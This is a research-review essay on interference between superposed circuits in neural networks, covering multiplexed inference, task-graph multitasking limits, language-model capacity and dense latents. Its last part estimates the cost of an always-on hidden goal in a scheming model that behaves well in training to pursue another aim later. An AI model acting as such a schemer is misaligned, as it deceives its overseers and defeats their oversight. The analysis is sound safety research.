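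In Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance of the error is proportional to the square of the number of active inputs and inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Going from three active inputs to four therefore raises the variance by 78 percent, unless the network also has 78 percent more neurons. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks stopped computing ANDs and instead output, for each pair of inputs, roughly 0.4 times the number of active inputs in that pair.

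These dense circuits don't contradict Linsefors and Bushnaq's prediction that circuits will use few neurons, because a single hidden layer with exact inputs has no noise from earlier layers to block.

### Learned routing codes

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked in trained networks for the output channels from Adler and Shavit's theoretical construction. One network had 16 inputs in eight pairs and had to report whether both inputs in any pair were on. After training, the two inputs in a pair had nearly identical weights on the neurons that counted towards a positive answer. One pair used six of these neurons, another used four, and they shared two. Neurons that counted against a positive answer helped cancel the false signals from overlaps.

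The network had 16 neurons, so each pair could have had its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes gradient descent, the standard training procedure, more likely to reach an overlapping arrangement and stay there. If so, some interference in trained networks may be avoidable, and finding shared neurons doesn't prove that a network had too few to keep its codes separate.

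Adler and colleagues also tested when training begins to fail. They trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas made of clauses, each requiring four inputs to be on, and increased the number of clauses. Training error appeared once there were about as many clauses as neurons. They attribute this to a limit on how many codes can fit. On this task, sharing neurons did not let the networks learn many more clauses than they had neurons without error, although the theoretical ceiling for computing many separate ANDs grows almost with the square of the number of neurons.

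## Networks trained to process several inputs at once

Engineers have trained full-sized image classifiers and transformers to process several inputs in one forward pass, with the inputs sharing neurons, because this takes less computing time per input. All the inputs go through the same function, so each added input increases how much the network computes at once without giving it another function to store. The accuracy lost with each added input gives an estimate of the interference from running extra circuits, in networks far larger than those that learned absolute values or ANDs.

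### Binding each input to a key

*DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) passed up to 40 sentences at once through a 12-layer transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each sentence gets a slot, and each slot has a fixed random vector as its key. The network multiplies every token's vector by the key of its slot, coordinate by coordinate, and averages the results over the slots. The transformer then processes a single mixed sequence.

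Suppose for simplicity that there are two inputs, x and y, that the keys a and b contain only +1 and −1, and that the network adds the results instead of averaging them. Writing ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the mixture is

s = a ⊙ x + b ⊙ y.

Multiplying by a again gives

a ⊙ s = x + (a ⊙ b ⊙ y),

because every coordinate of a squares to 1. The second term is y with random signs, so it adds noise just as random feature directions do. With N inputs of equal length, the noise in reading one direction is about √((N − 1)/D) of that length. In 768 dimensions this is 0.04 for two inputs, 0.16 for 20 and 0.23 for 40.

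DataMUX separates the outputs using marker tokens at the start of each sentence. The transformer's output at a slot's marker serves as a label for that slot. A small network uses this label and the mixed output to produce the result for the sentence in that slot.

Murahari and colleagues found that training the transformer on the task alone failed. They first had to train it to reproduce the tokens of individual sentences from the mixture, which it did almost perfectly for up to 20 sentences. Since the sentences are still recoverable at that number, any loss of accuracy on other tasks must come mostly from computing with the mixture.

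Computing is harder because a ReLU applied to a sum does not give the sum of two ReLUs. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem in an image classifier by keeping its layers close to linear. It penalised layers for changing the dot products between activations, so that nearly perpendicular inputs stay nearly perpendicular, and replaced the ReLU with a learned blend of a ReLU and a function that passes its input through unchanged. After the last shared layer, a separate learned matrix for each slot extracts that slot's result.

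### Accuracy as the number of inputs grows

When processing 40 sentences at once, the DataMUX transformer lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy in judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its results section reports a drop of 10 to 15 percent for MNLI and for finding names in text, while its abstract reports less than 4 percent for MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI also varied by about 10 points between input slots.

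Murahari and colleagues also tried giving each sentence its own block of the 768 dimensions, so that the sentences didn't overlap. This failed beyond ten sentences, when each had fewer than 77 dimensions. Reserving space worked better for an always-on circuit in the hand-built networks, but that circuit needed only a few neurons, and a whole sentence needs many more dimensions.

Menet and colleagues reported more exact figures for a 28-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They trained a separate network for each number of images, and also a single network with four slots that can take one, two or four images. When this network receives only one image, it puts a copy in every slot and averages the four outputs.

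| Images per pass | CIFAR-10, separate networks | CIFAR-10, single network | CIFAR-100, separate networks | CIFAR-100, single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 96.4% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

The separate networks only partly isolate the interference from running several inputs at once, because a network with four slots has to apply its function to four differently encoded kinds of input, which may also use up weights. The single network's results roughly separate these two effects. Preparing its weights for four slots lowers its accuracy on one image by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. Filling the slots with four different images, with the weights unchanged, lowers accuracy by another 1.7 and 4.3 points, so most of the loss comes from processing different images at once. The split is rough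 because averaging four outputs for the same image improves accuracy, which makes the first loss look smaller and the second look larger.

The method of combining inputs also affects accuracy. With 16 handwritten digits per pass, a small version of Menet and colleagues' network classified 80 percent correctly, compared with 53 percent for DataMUX.

Transformers have an additional problem with attention, the operation that moves information between token positions. Attention gives each pair of positions a score. In DataMUX, all the sentences in the mixture share that score, so they interfere with one another's attention patterns. Menet and colleagues argue that this went unnoticed because none of the DataMUX test tasks needs attention. On two artificial tasks that do need it, DataMUX reached 20 and 6 percent with only two inputs. Menet and colleagues' own transformer, which uses a form of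 attention that never reduces the comparison between positions to a single score, reached 97 and 99 percent.

They also derived an upper limit on the probability that the other slots distort a comparison by more than a given proportion. To keep this limit constant, the dimension must grow with the square of the number of other slots, so going from two slots to four takes nine times as many dimensions. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled, three times as many would be enough.

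Sharing the ordinary neuron layers lowered the average score more than sharing attention did. An ordinary network with one input averaged 61 percent over five tasks. With four inputs, a one-layer version of the transformer averaged 56 percent when only attention was shared and 48 percent when the neuron layers were shared too.

Later work shows a similar decline. In *MUX-PLMs*, a follow-up to DataMUX, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues called methods of this kind "not currently performant". *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), which applies the idea to wireless communication and uses the same type of image network as Menet and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell from 97.0 percent with two tasks to 93.1 percent with eight. Doubling the number of filters in the layer that handles tasks separately improved accuracy, especially with more tasks. These methods generally train the main network on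 mixtures from the start, but *RevMUX* (2024) keeps the weights of an already trained language model fixed.

### Storing fifty models and running one

The opposite arrangement keeps many functions in the weights and runs one at a time. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, gave keys to whole models instead of inputs. They multiply each model's weights by its key and add the results into a single weight matrix W. To run model k, the network multiplies the input by that model's key, c_k:

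W(c_k ⊙ x) = W_k x + noise.

One experiment used 50 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different random order. The network learned the tasks one after another, which normally makes a network forget the earlier ones. With keys and 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, its accuracy on the first task hardly changed after it had learned the other 49. In a comparison of methods, average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 97.6 percent with keys and 61.8 percent without.

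Storage still causes noise in this design. The weights of all the other models also multiply the input, and no threshold removes their contribution as one does for idle circuits in the packing design. Cheung and colleagues estimate that the variance of this noise, relative to the squared signal, is proportional to (K − 1)/M for K stored models and a layer with M inputs. If the constant of proportionality is 1, storing 50 models gives a ratio of 0.38 in a layer with 128 inputs and 0.024 in one with 2,048. Each additional model adds about 0.0005 to the ratio in the wider layer.

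Running a second model in the same pass would be far more harmful. If the layer received c₁ ⊙ x + c₂ ⊙ y, it would output W₁x + W₂y plus noise. The same neurons would hold both results at full strength, with no key to separate them. The design can therefore store 50 models with little loss, but it cannot run two at once without another way to separate their outputs.

### Task graphs and the limits of multitasking

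Similarly, people know how to do thousands of things but can rarely do more than one or two demanding ones at a time. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Multitasking versus multiplexing* that this is because tasks share representations. People can fairly easily learn to repeat spoken words while typing out a written text, because the two tasks use separate pathways. Reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder, because both tasks need the same representations of word sounds and spelling, but for different words. In the paper's simulations, the best number of tasks to run at once fell steeply with even modest sharing, and making the system larger hardly helped.

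A task graph has a set of input nodes, a set of output nodes, and a line from an input to an output for each task the network has learned. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other.

Feng and colleagues give an example with a colour word printed in coloured ink. Suppose that a person has learned three tasks:

- say the colour of the ink (ink → speech)
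- read the word aloud (word → speech)
- press a button that depends on the word (word → button)

Naming the ink and pressing the button have different inputs and outputs, but attending to the word also activates the habit of reading it aloud, which interferes with naming the ink. So only one of the three tasks can run without interference. A person who had never learned to read aloud could name the ink and press the button together.

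*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) defines multitasking capacity for the worst case. Any set of k tasks with different inputs and different outputs has a largest group that can run together without conflict. The capacity is the smallest share of the k tasks that this group makes up, across all such sets.

One example is the graph formed by the corners and edges of a cube. It has four inputs and four outputs, and each input connects to every output except the one with the same number. The tasks 1 → 2 and 2 → 1 can run together because the connections 1 → 1 and 2 → 2 do not exist. But every pair of tasks among 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4 and 4 → 1 conflicts, so only one of these can run at a time, and the capacity for four tasks is 1/4.

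In larger graphs, capacity depends on how many tasks share each input and output. If there are n inputs and n outputs, each used by d tasks, Alon and colleagues prove that there is some set of n tasks, no two sharing an input or output, in which at most 9n/√d can run together. When d is 900, that is at most 30 percent of the set. The limit is stricter in deeper networks.

This limit on the number of simultaneous tasks rises in proportion to n if d stays fixed, but only in proportion to √n if d grows along with n. In the second case, a network 100 times as large could run at most about ten times as many of the worst-case tasks. A larger share of tasks can run together when the set is small. Alon and colleagues construct graphs in which at least half of any sufficiently small set can run together, and *Multitasking Capacity* (2018) gives further constructions with a capacity close to one half.

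In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) studied 480 small networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. They identified conflicting tasks by comparing the network's average activations on each task. The size of the largest set of tasks without conflicts predicted almost perfectly how many tasks a network could perform at once with 90 percent accuracy.

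In the theory of Petri and colleagues, the maximum number of tasks that can run together grows in proportion to network size if the tasks can be chosen freely, but the expected number for randomly chosen tasks grows much more slowly. The theory treats interference as all or nothing, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### From separate inputs to circuits in one model

In a task graph, a shared representation can serve only one task at a time. DataMUX uses keys to remove this restriction, so it can hold 20 sentences in the same neurons. The limits from task graphs therefore apply most directly when two computations use the same features, in the same code, for different content. This could happen in a language model if a goal concerned one person, the text concerned another, and both computations used the same features to represent a person's traits.

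But circuits in one model all work on the same text, so they will often need the same value from a shared feature. If a goal circuit and a grammar circuit both depend on whether the text is in French, they can use the same feature without conflict.

The accuracy curves are also a poor guide to how much interference comes from running a single extra circuit. Their inputs are unrelated and come from outside, and the network must process them all at once and with full accuracy, with a complete run of the classifier for each. The 0.6-point loss from adding a second CIFAR-10 image is therefore closer to the effect of running a second copy of the whole network than to the effect of running one more circuit. A goal circuit might be a small part of a model's activity and might tolerate some errors.

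On the other hand, these networks may have had unusually large spare capacity. Murahari and colleagues found that smaller transformers were competitive on the same language tasks but could handle only about 20 sentences at once well, compared with 40 for the larger one. A language model that already uses all its capacity for its ordinary work might lose more from each addition.

Training also affects how much computations interfere with each other. Petri and colleagues trained their networks on one task at a time, and conflicting tasks then failed when run together. DataMUX and MIMONets were trained on mixtures of inputs and learned to keep them separate. An always-on circuit would be active on every training example once it formed, so training could adapt the rest of the model to its interference.

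## Interference and capacity in large language models

A language model stores its circuits in a fixed number of weights and runs them in a fixed width. Either the weights or the width could run out first, and ordinary models do not show which, because developers usually increase both together.

### Loss and width

A language model's loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute much of this fall to weaker interference in wider models.

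They began with small networks that had to store up to 10,240 features in far fewer dimensions and then reproduce them. By changing how strongly training shrank the weights, they could make a network either represent the most common features well and drop the rest, or represent all of them with overlapping directions. When a network dropped features, its loss depended on how common those features were. When it represented them all, the loss came from the overlaps and was roughly proportional to 1/D, unless a few features were far more common than the others.

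The 1/D is the average squared overlap between random directions, which even the best arrangement hardly reduces when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

The loss in these networks was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, so it grew as k/D, the square of the noise formula √(k/D). A network going from ten active features to eleven must be 10 percent wider to keep such a loss constant. Across DeepMind's family of Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as D^2.52, so 10 percent more width would mean about 27 percent more parameters. If 1,000 features were already active, one more would take only about 0.25 percent more parameters.

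Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/D. They also fitted the models' losses with

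loss = C/D^a + constant,

where the constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the small networks' value of 1. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on size.

The match does not show that interference causes the loss. Doubling the width of a Chinchilla model multiplies its parameters by about 5.7, so the loss would fall steadily with width even if it depended only on the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues also mention a different theory, in which the loss is proportional to 1/D because many noisy copies of the same computation average out. The overlaps in the output head are also weak evidence. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05 percent of the lowest possible cross-talk, so a head could have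 overlaps near 1/D without any special arrangement.

Shi and colleagues point out that measurements of the output head do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Liu and colleagues expect the transformer's layers to add a separate loss that depends on depth. They think this loss will matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper.

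### More neurons with the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two limits by giving networks more neurons without more weights. Most of their networks had a single hidden layer. After a first round of training, they split each neuron into two or four new ones and divided its input weights among them so that no two shared an input. Splitting duplicates the output weights, so they removed the smallest weights until the total matched the original. They then trained the split network and an unsplit copy for the same length of time.

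In one test, a network with eight neurons had to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. Its accuracy was 78.7 percent. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7 percent, and a split that kept each group's inputs together raised it to 99.4 percent.

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, which occur when one neuron receives all the inputs of two different groups. In the unsplit network, every pair of groups collides in every neuron. With many inputs, randomly splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 128. But in a network as small as this one, a random split leaves about 40 percent of the groups without any neuron that receives all four of their inputs. This probably explains why the grouped split did better.

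The method also helped with image recognition. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the network receives each photograph as a list of 512 numbers from CLIP, an existing image model.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit network | Randomly split network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

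The gain nearly disappears once the network has enough neurons for the task, and the number needed depends on how many classes the network has to distinguish. With ten neurons, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points for 40 image classes and 5.9 for 100. At 32 neurons, splitting each neuron into four helped about as much as adding 20 percent more weights.

Extra weights cannot explain these gains, but extra neurons might help for reasons other than interference. A layer with four neurons can pass only four numbers to the output, and splitting neurons raises that limit. Kong and colleagues therefore tested networks with the same number of neurons and weights as the split networks, but in which the new neurons could share inputs. These generally did worse, which supports the interference explanation. An earlier study, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), found that wider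 networks with sparse weights performed significantly worse than narrower, dense ones that used a similar amount of computation. The two results are compatible, because a network can have few non-zero weights and still require a lot of computation.

Small networks, then, can run out of neurons before they run out of weights. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers. A language model has thousands of neurons per layer, but it also has far more to distinguish than 100 kinds of image, so its position on this curve is unknown.

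### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information small transformers can store by training them on random sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The improvement in its predictions, measured in bits, is the amount of information it has stored. With more training data, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

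Most of the models, which had between 80,000 and 7 million parameters, stored between 3 and 4 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a weight are therefore not usable for memorising. Interference may be one reason, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the limits of training.

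Other set-ups give lower figures:

- Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of weights added to an already trained model. This is a lower bound.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels.

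According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of neurons and use only a few of them for each token. The same paper reports that these models kept nearly all of their storage capacity even though most of their weights were idle at any moment. A model's storage capacity therefore depends on all its weights, including those it is not using on the current token.

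In practice, weights are scarce relative to training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. An extra circuit uses little of this capacity. One with 1,000 weights displaces 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes, of memorised data.

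These experiments say little about running costs, because continuing a random sequence requires the model to recall only one memory.

### How many circuits real models hold

In theory, a network can hold up to about one circuit parameter per weight. Bushnaq's early decomposition of GPT-2 Small rarely found more parts in a layer than the layer has neurons, which suggests that the model has far fewer circuits than this limit allows. Each part is the simplest possible piece of a weight matrix, reading from one direction and writing to one other.

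A model may have no weights to spare even if it has far fewer parts than weights. Each neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 weights for reading from the residual stream and 768 for writing to it. If a layer has one part per neuron, there are 1,536 weights for each part, and the parts may be large circuits that use all of them.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate crowding from activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, called a latent, stands for a candidate feature. If latent i accounts for a share p_i of the total activation, the effective number of features is

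F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one latent has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of crowding. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, crowding was greatest in the early blocks of neurons and then declined. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more than about one effective feature per neuron. Rarely active latents add little to F, so it measures what a model uses more than everything it stores.

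Individual circuits can be small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, let the top ones respond normally and held the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

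This fits Linsefors and Bushnaq's prediction that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons, but it does not show how many other circuits use the same 200. Other behaviours involve far more of the network. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prakash and colleagues, who had to remove 2,538 latents to change how a Gemma model refuses requests.

The averaging also hides neurons that do the same thing on every input. Holding such a neuron at its average preserves its effect, so the method excludes it from the circuit even if the task depends on it.

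Borobia and colleagues looked for crowding in published weights, using 24 sparse autoencoders and the output weights of 16 blocks of neurons from a language model. Even with the best linear readout, cross-talk in all 40 sets of weights was 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum, while random directions almost reached that minimum. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7 percent of the minimum, so the excess came from what the models had learned.

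Some of this extra overlap may be useful. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because they are related. For example, the days of the week may lie in a common plane because a model needs to represent their order. The minimum that Borobia and colleagues use counts overlap between every pair of features equally, even if the two never occur together. The excess therefore does not show that these models have more harmful interference than random codes would.

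### What one more circuit costs in an uncrowded model

If real models hold only about as many circuits as neurons, running another circuit should cause less interference than it would near the theoretical limit. In the packing example, a sixth active circuit would add error variance of about 0.002 per layer if the model stored 1,000 circuits, compared with about 0.006 if it stored 5,000.

The 1,000 circuits would also fit without sharing neurons, which would remove even this interference. But the network would still need 100 weights per layer to store each circuit, however few circuits it held.

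That effect is still small for a single circuit. One part with 1,536 weights would take up about 0.001 percent of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters.

Two circuits in a transformer can interfere with each other in the residual stream even if they share no neurons.

### Directions active on many tokens

Some features are almost always active. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as sparse-autoencoder latents active on more than a tenth of tokens. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

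They first checked that the dense latents were not a by-product of the autoencoder. They removed all the directions these latents span from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, many dense ones still appeared. Most of the dense activity therefore lies in a particular subspace, a limited set of dimensions within the activations.

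The dense latents span a small subspace. In layer 25, near the output, 21 of them raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These 21 are a fifth of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105. Even if each of the 105 had its own dimension, together they would take up less than 5 percent of the residual stream. Many also form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that two latents cover the positive and negative sides of a single line.

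Besides the letter of the next token, dense latents track position in a sentence, paragraph or text, and whether a word carries much meaning. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of these latents and suspect that some are mixtures of several rarer features.

The removal experiment shows that dense features lie in a subspace, but not that rarer features lie outside it. Some evidence suggests that the two are partly separated. Sun and colleagues examined ten directions in layer 25 that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Of the latents that align strongly with these directions, 75 percent were dense, compared with fewer than 1 percent of all latents in the layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found a broader division, in which about a quarter of latents lie mostly in one quarter of the dimensions and the rest lie mostly in the other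 dimensions. The latents in the smaller group respond to a narrower range of tokens, which does not necessarily mean they are active less often.

Reserving a dimension for a feature that is nearly always active would add less noise than keeping that feature in the shared pool. Removing one of the 2,304 dimensions from the pool raises the typical noise by 0.02 percent, while adding an eleventh active feature raises it by about 5 percent. In the toy models, frequent features also tended to have their own dimensions.

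The subspace of dense latents also stays nearly the same from layer 10 to layer 22, so later layers could keep reading the same directions. Some of them seem to hold different content in different texts. One pair of latents in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and asked another language model which of the two concepts each continuation resembled. For the 11 most responsive pairs, at most about 5 percent of the judgements were unclear when the concepts came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. A model may therefore be able to track its current topic with a few reusable directions instead of a permanent one for each topic.

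A reserved direction can still affect other features through normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. If a circuit adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and half as long, the stream becomes 12 percent longer, and rescaling makes every other feature 11 percent weaker. If the added vector is a tenth as long, the other features shrink by 0.5 percent.

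Gemma 2 2B seems to use this effect. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of dense latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The change was much smaller when they kept the rescaling at its original value.

### Adding the same vector to every token

Activation steering can also make a direction active everywhere. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, often at every token, to push a model towards some concept. Ivanov and colleagues note that this often shifts other concepts unintentionally, which they attribute to features sharing directions.

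Adding a vector c changes the readout of feature i by w_i · c. In 2,304 dimensions, a vector five times as long as a typical active feature changes the readout of an unrelated feature by about 0.1, and it can change the readout of a related feature much more. These changes recur on every token where the researchers add the vector.

Training with the vector in place could remove much of this interference. Suppose that a layer normally computes ReLU(Wx + b) and now receives x + c instead of x. If training changes the bias to b − Wc, the layer computes

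ReLU(W(x + c) + b − Wc) = ReLU(Wx + b),

which is exactly its original output. Training could make this correction for the neurons that the vector disturbs and leave it out for those that the vector is supposed to influence. The correction is less exact in a transformer, because a longer stream also changes the rescaling. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have no biases in their blocks of neurons and would need to adapt in another way.

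Steering a model that was not trained with the steering signal therefore probably causes more interference than an equally strong constant signal that was present during training. But the outputs of most useful circuits depend on the text, and a fixed bias can cancel only their average. To avoid interference from the part that varies, the model has to keep it in directions that other circuits do not read.

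## The price of a long-term goal that runs on every token

An older way to measure the overhead of a hidden goal is to count the reasoning steps and parameters it requires. Estimates of this kind come from a debate about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves another goal that it will pursue later.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the model needs ten steps to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion "do well in training", and starts on its task only afterwards, that reasoning uses 10 of the 10,000 steps, or 0.1 percent of the computation available for the task.

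Scheming might also save parameters. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, so a schemer's goal can be very simple. A model that directly pursues what its developers reward may need a more complicated one. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The simpler goal then saves at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters, while the extra reasoning that scheming requires uses a thousand times as large a share of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning matters more, which would count against scheming.

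The comparison treats a percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters as interchangeable. Carlsmith calls the comparison initial and hazy, and points out several ways it could fail. The ten steps cause no delay if the model performs them in parallel with the start of its task. A model with some form of memory does not have to repeat the decision on every forward pass, although a stored conclusion takes up space much as a goal does. The reasoning may also need its own circuits in the weights, in which case it uses parameters as well as time.

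Parallel reasoning removes the delay but not the interference, because circuits that run side by side are the ones that disturb each other.

### The dispute over speed priors

Researchers also disagree about whether training favours faster computations. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose argued that it doesn't, because training searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. On this argument, a preference for faster programs or smaller circuits would not favour one parameter setting over another.

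Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Musings on the Speed Prior*, replied that it is easy to restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose asked for an example. Hubinger also said that a preference for small circuits had once seemed like a possible way to rule out deceptive models but no longer did, and that he expected more from experiments than theory.

Interference penalizes extra circuits in a way that fits Belrose's description of training. Among networks of the same size and running time, one that keeps more circuits active has noisier readouts, which tend to make its predictions worse. Worse predictions raise the training loss, so this penalty does not depend on a separate preference for speed. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities: extra reasoning might lower a model's reward, or training might favour fast models regardless of reward. Belrose's objection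 applies only to the second.

Training does respond to interference, at least in small networks, as the shrunken outputs in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network showed.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that running time can mean the longest time a program takes on any input or its average time over many inputs. The increase in loss from interference is an average, because the loss is averaged over training examples.

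Developers could also penalize active circuits deliberately. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests adding a penalty to the loss for the total number of activations in a forward pass. Interference already works somewhat like this penalty, except that it also depends on which circuits share neurons.

### What one extra circuit costs

There seems to be no published estimate of the interference from an always-on goal, but we can estimate it with the formula for the noise variance of packed circuits, zTd²/D² per layer. In the example network, with D = 10,000 neurons per layer, T = 5,000 stored circuits of d = 10 neurons and z = 5 active circuits, the variance is 0.025 per layer.

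The table shows how much adding one more circuit of the same size raises the noise variance, and how many of the stored circuits the network would have to lose to bring the noise back to its old level.

| State of the new circuit | Change in the formula | Added noise variance | Stored circuits displaced | Weights taken per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | T + 1 | 1/T = 0.02% | 1 | 100 |
| Always on, sharing neurons | z + 1 | 1/z = 20% | about 833 | 100 |
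| Always on, ten dedicated neurons | D − d | about 2d/D = 0.2% | about 10 | about 200,000 |

With six active circuits instead of five, the network can store only about 4,167 circuits (5,000 × 5/6) at the old noise level. If ten neurons are reserved for the new circuit, the other circuits share the remaining 9,990, and the variance rises by a factor of (10,000/9,990)².

The formula leaves out the noise that active circuits directly cause in each other. Including it raises the figure for sharing from 20 to 21 percent. Under the stricter requirement that no circuit fails on any input, the always-on circuit displaces about 1,530 others instead of 833.

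The network could also keep all its circuits and grow wider. Offsetting 20 percent more noise variance takes 20 percent more weights, which is 20 million per layer, while the circuit itself has only 100 weights. In this model, almost all the weights needed to add a shared always-on circuit go toward offsetting its noise.

The ratio of running cost to storage cost, T/z = 1,000, coincidentally equals the ratio between Carlsmith's shares of computation and parameters.

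Dedicated neurons add less noise than sharing whenever 2d/D is less than 1/z, or

z < D/(2d).

In the example, this means fewer than 500 active circuits. The packing design only works if z is far below D/d, which is 1,000 here, so dedicated neurons are the better choice in almost every case where the design works.

An always-on circuit with dedicated neurons displaces about 2Td/D stored circuits. The ratio Td/D measures how crowded the network is, and it is 5 in the example. If the stored circuits just filled the layer, the ratio would be 1 and the always-on circuit would displace about two.

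Dedicating ten neurons to the goal removes all their connections with the rest of the layer from the shared pool. That takes about 2dD weights, or 200,000, while a shared circuit needs d², or 100. At 3.6 bits per weight, 200,000 weights could hold about 90 kilobytes of memorised text. However, they are only 0.2 percent of the layer's weights, and the goal's circuit can use some of them to communicate with other circuits.

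How well these figures apply to a real model depends on z, which nobody has measured. With 100 circuits already active, sharing would add 1 percent to the noise, five times as much as dedicated neurons would. Sun and colleagues' work on dense latents suggests that a language model can have about a hundred features active on more than a tenth of tokens, so one more may add little.

A goal might also need many more than ten neurons per layer. If it needed 100 such circuits on every token, sharing neurons would multiply the noise variance by 21. Giving the circuits 1,000 dedicated neurons would raise it by only 23 percent, but would take up a substantial part of the network and displace about 950 stored circuits.

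### Connecting the goal to other circuits

A goal with its own neurons must still connect to the rest of the network to affect behaviour, and those connections can bring back some of the interference that the separate neurons avoid.

If the goal's output switched on five otherwise idle circuits on every token, the number of active circuits would rise from five to ten. The noise variance would double, even though the goal itself had dedicated neurons.

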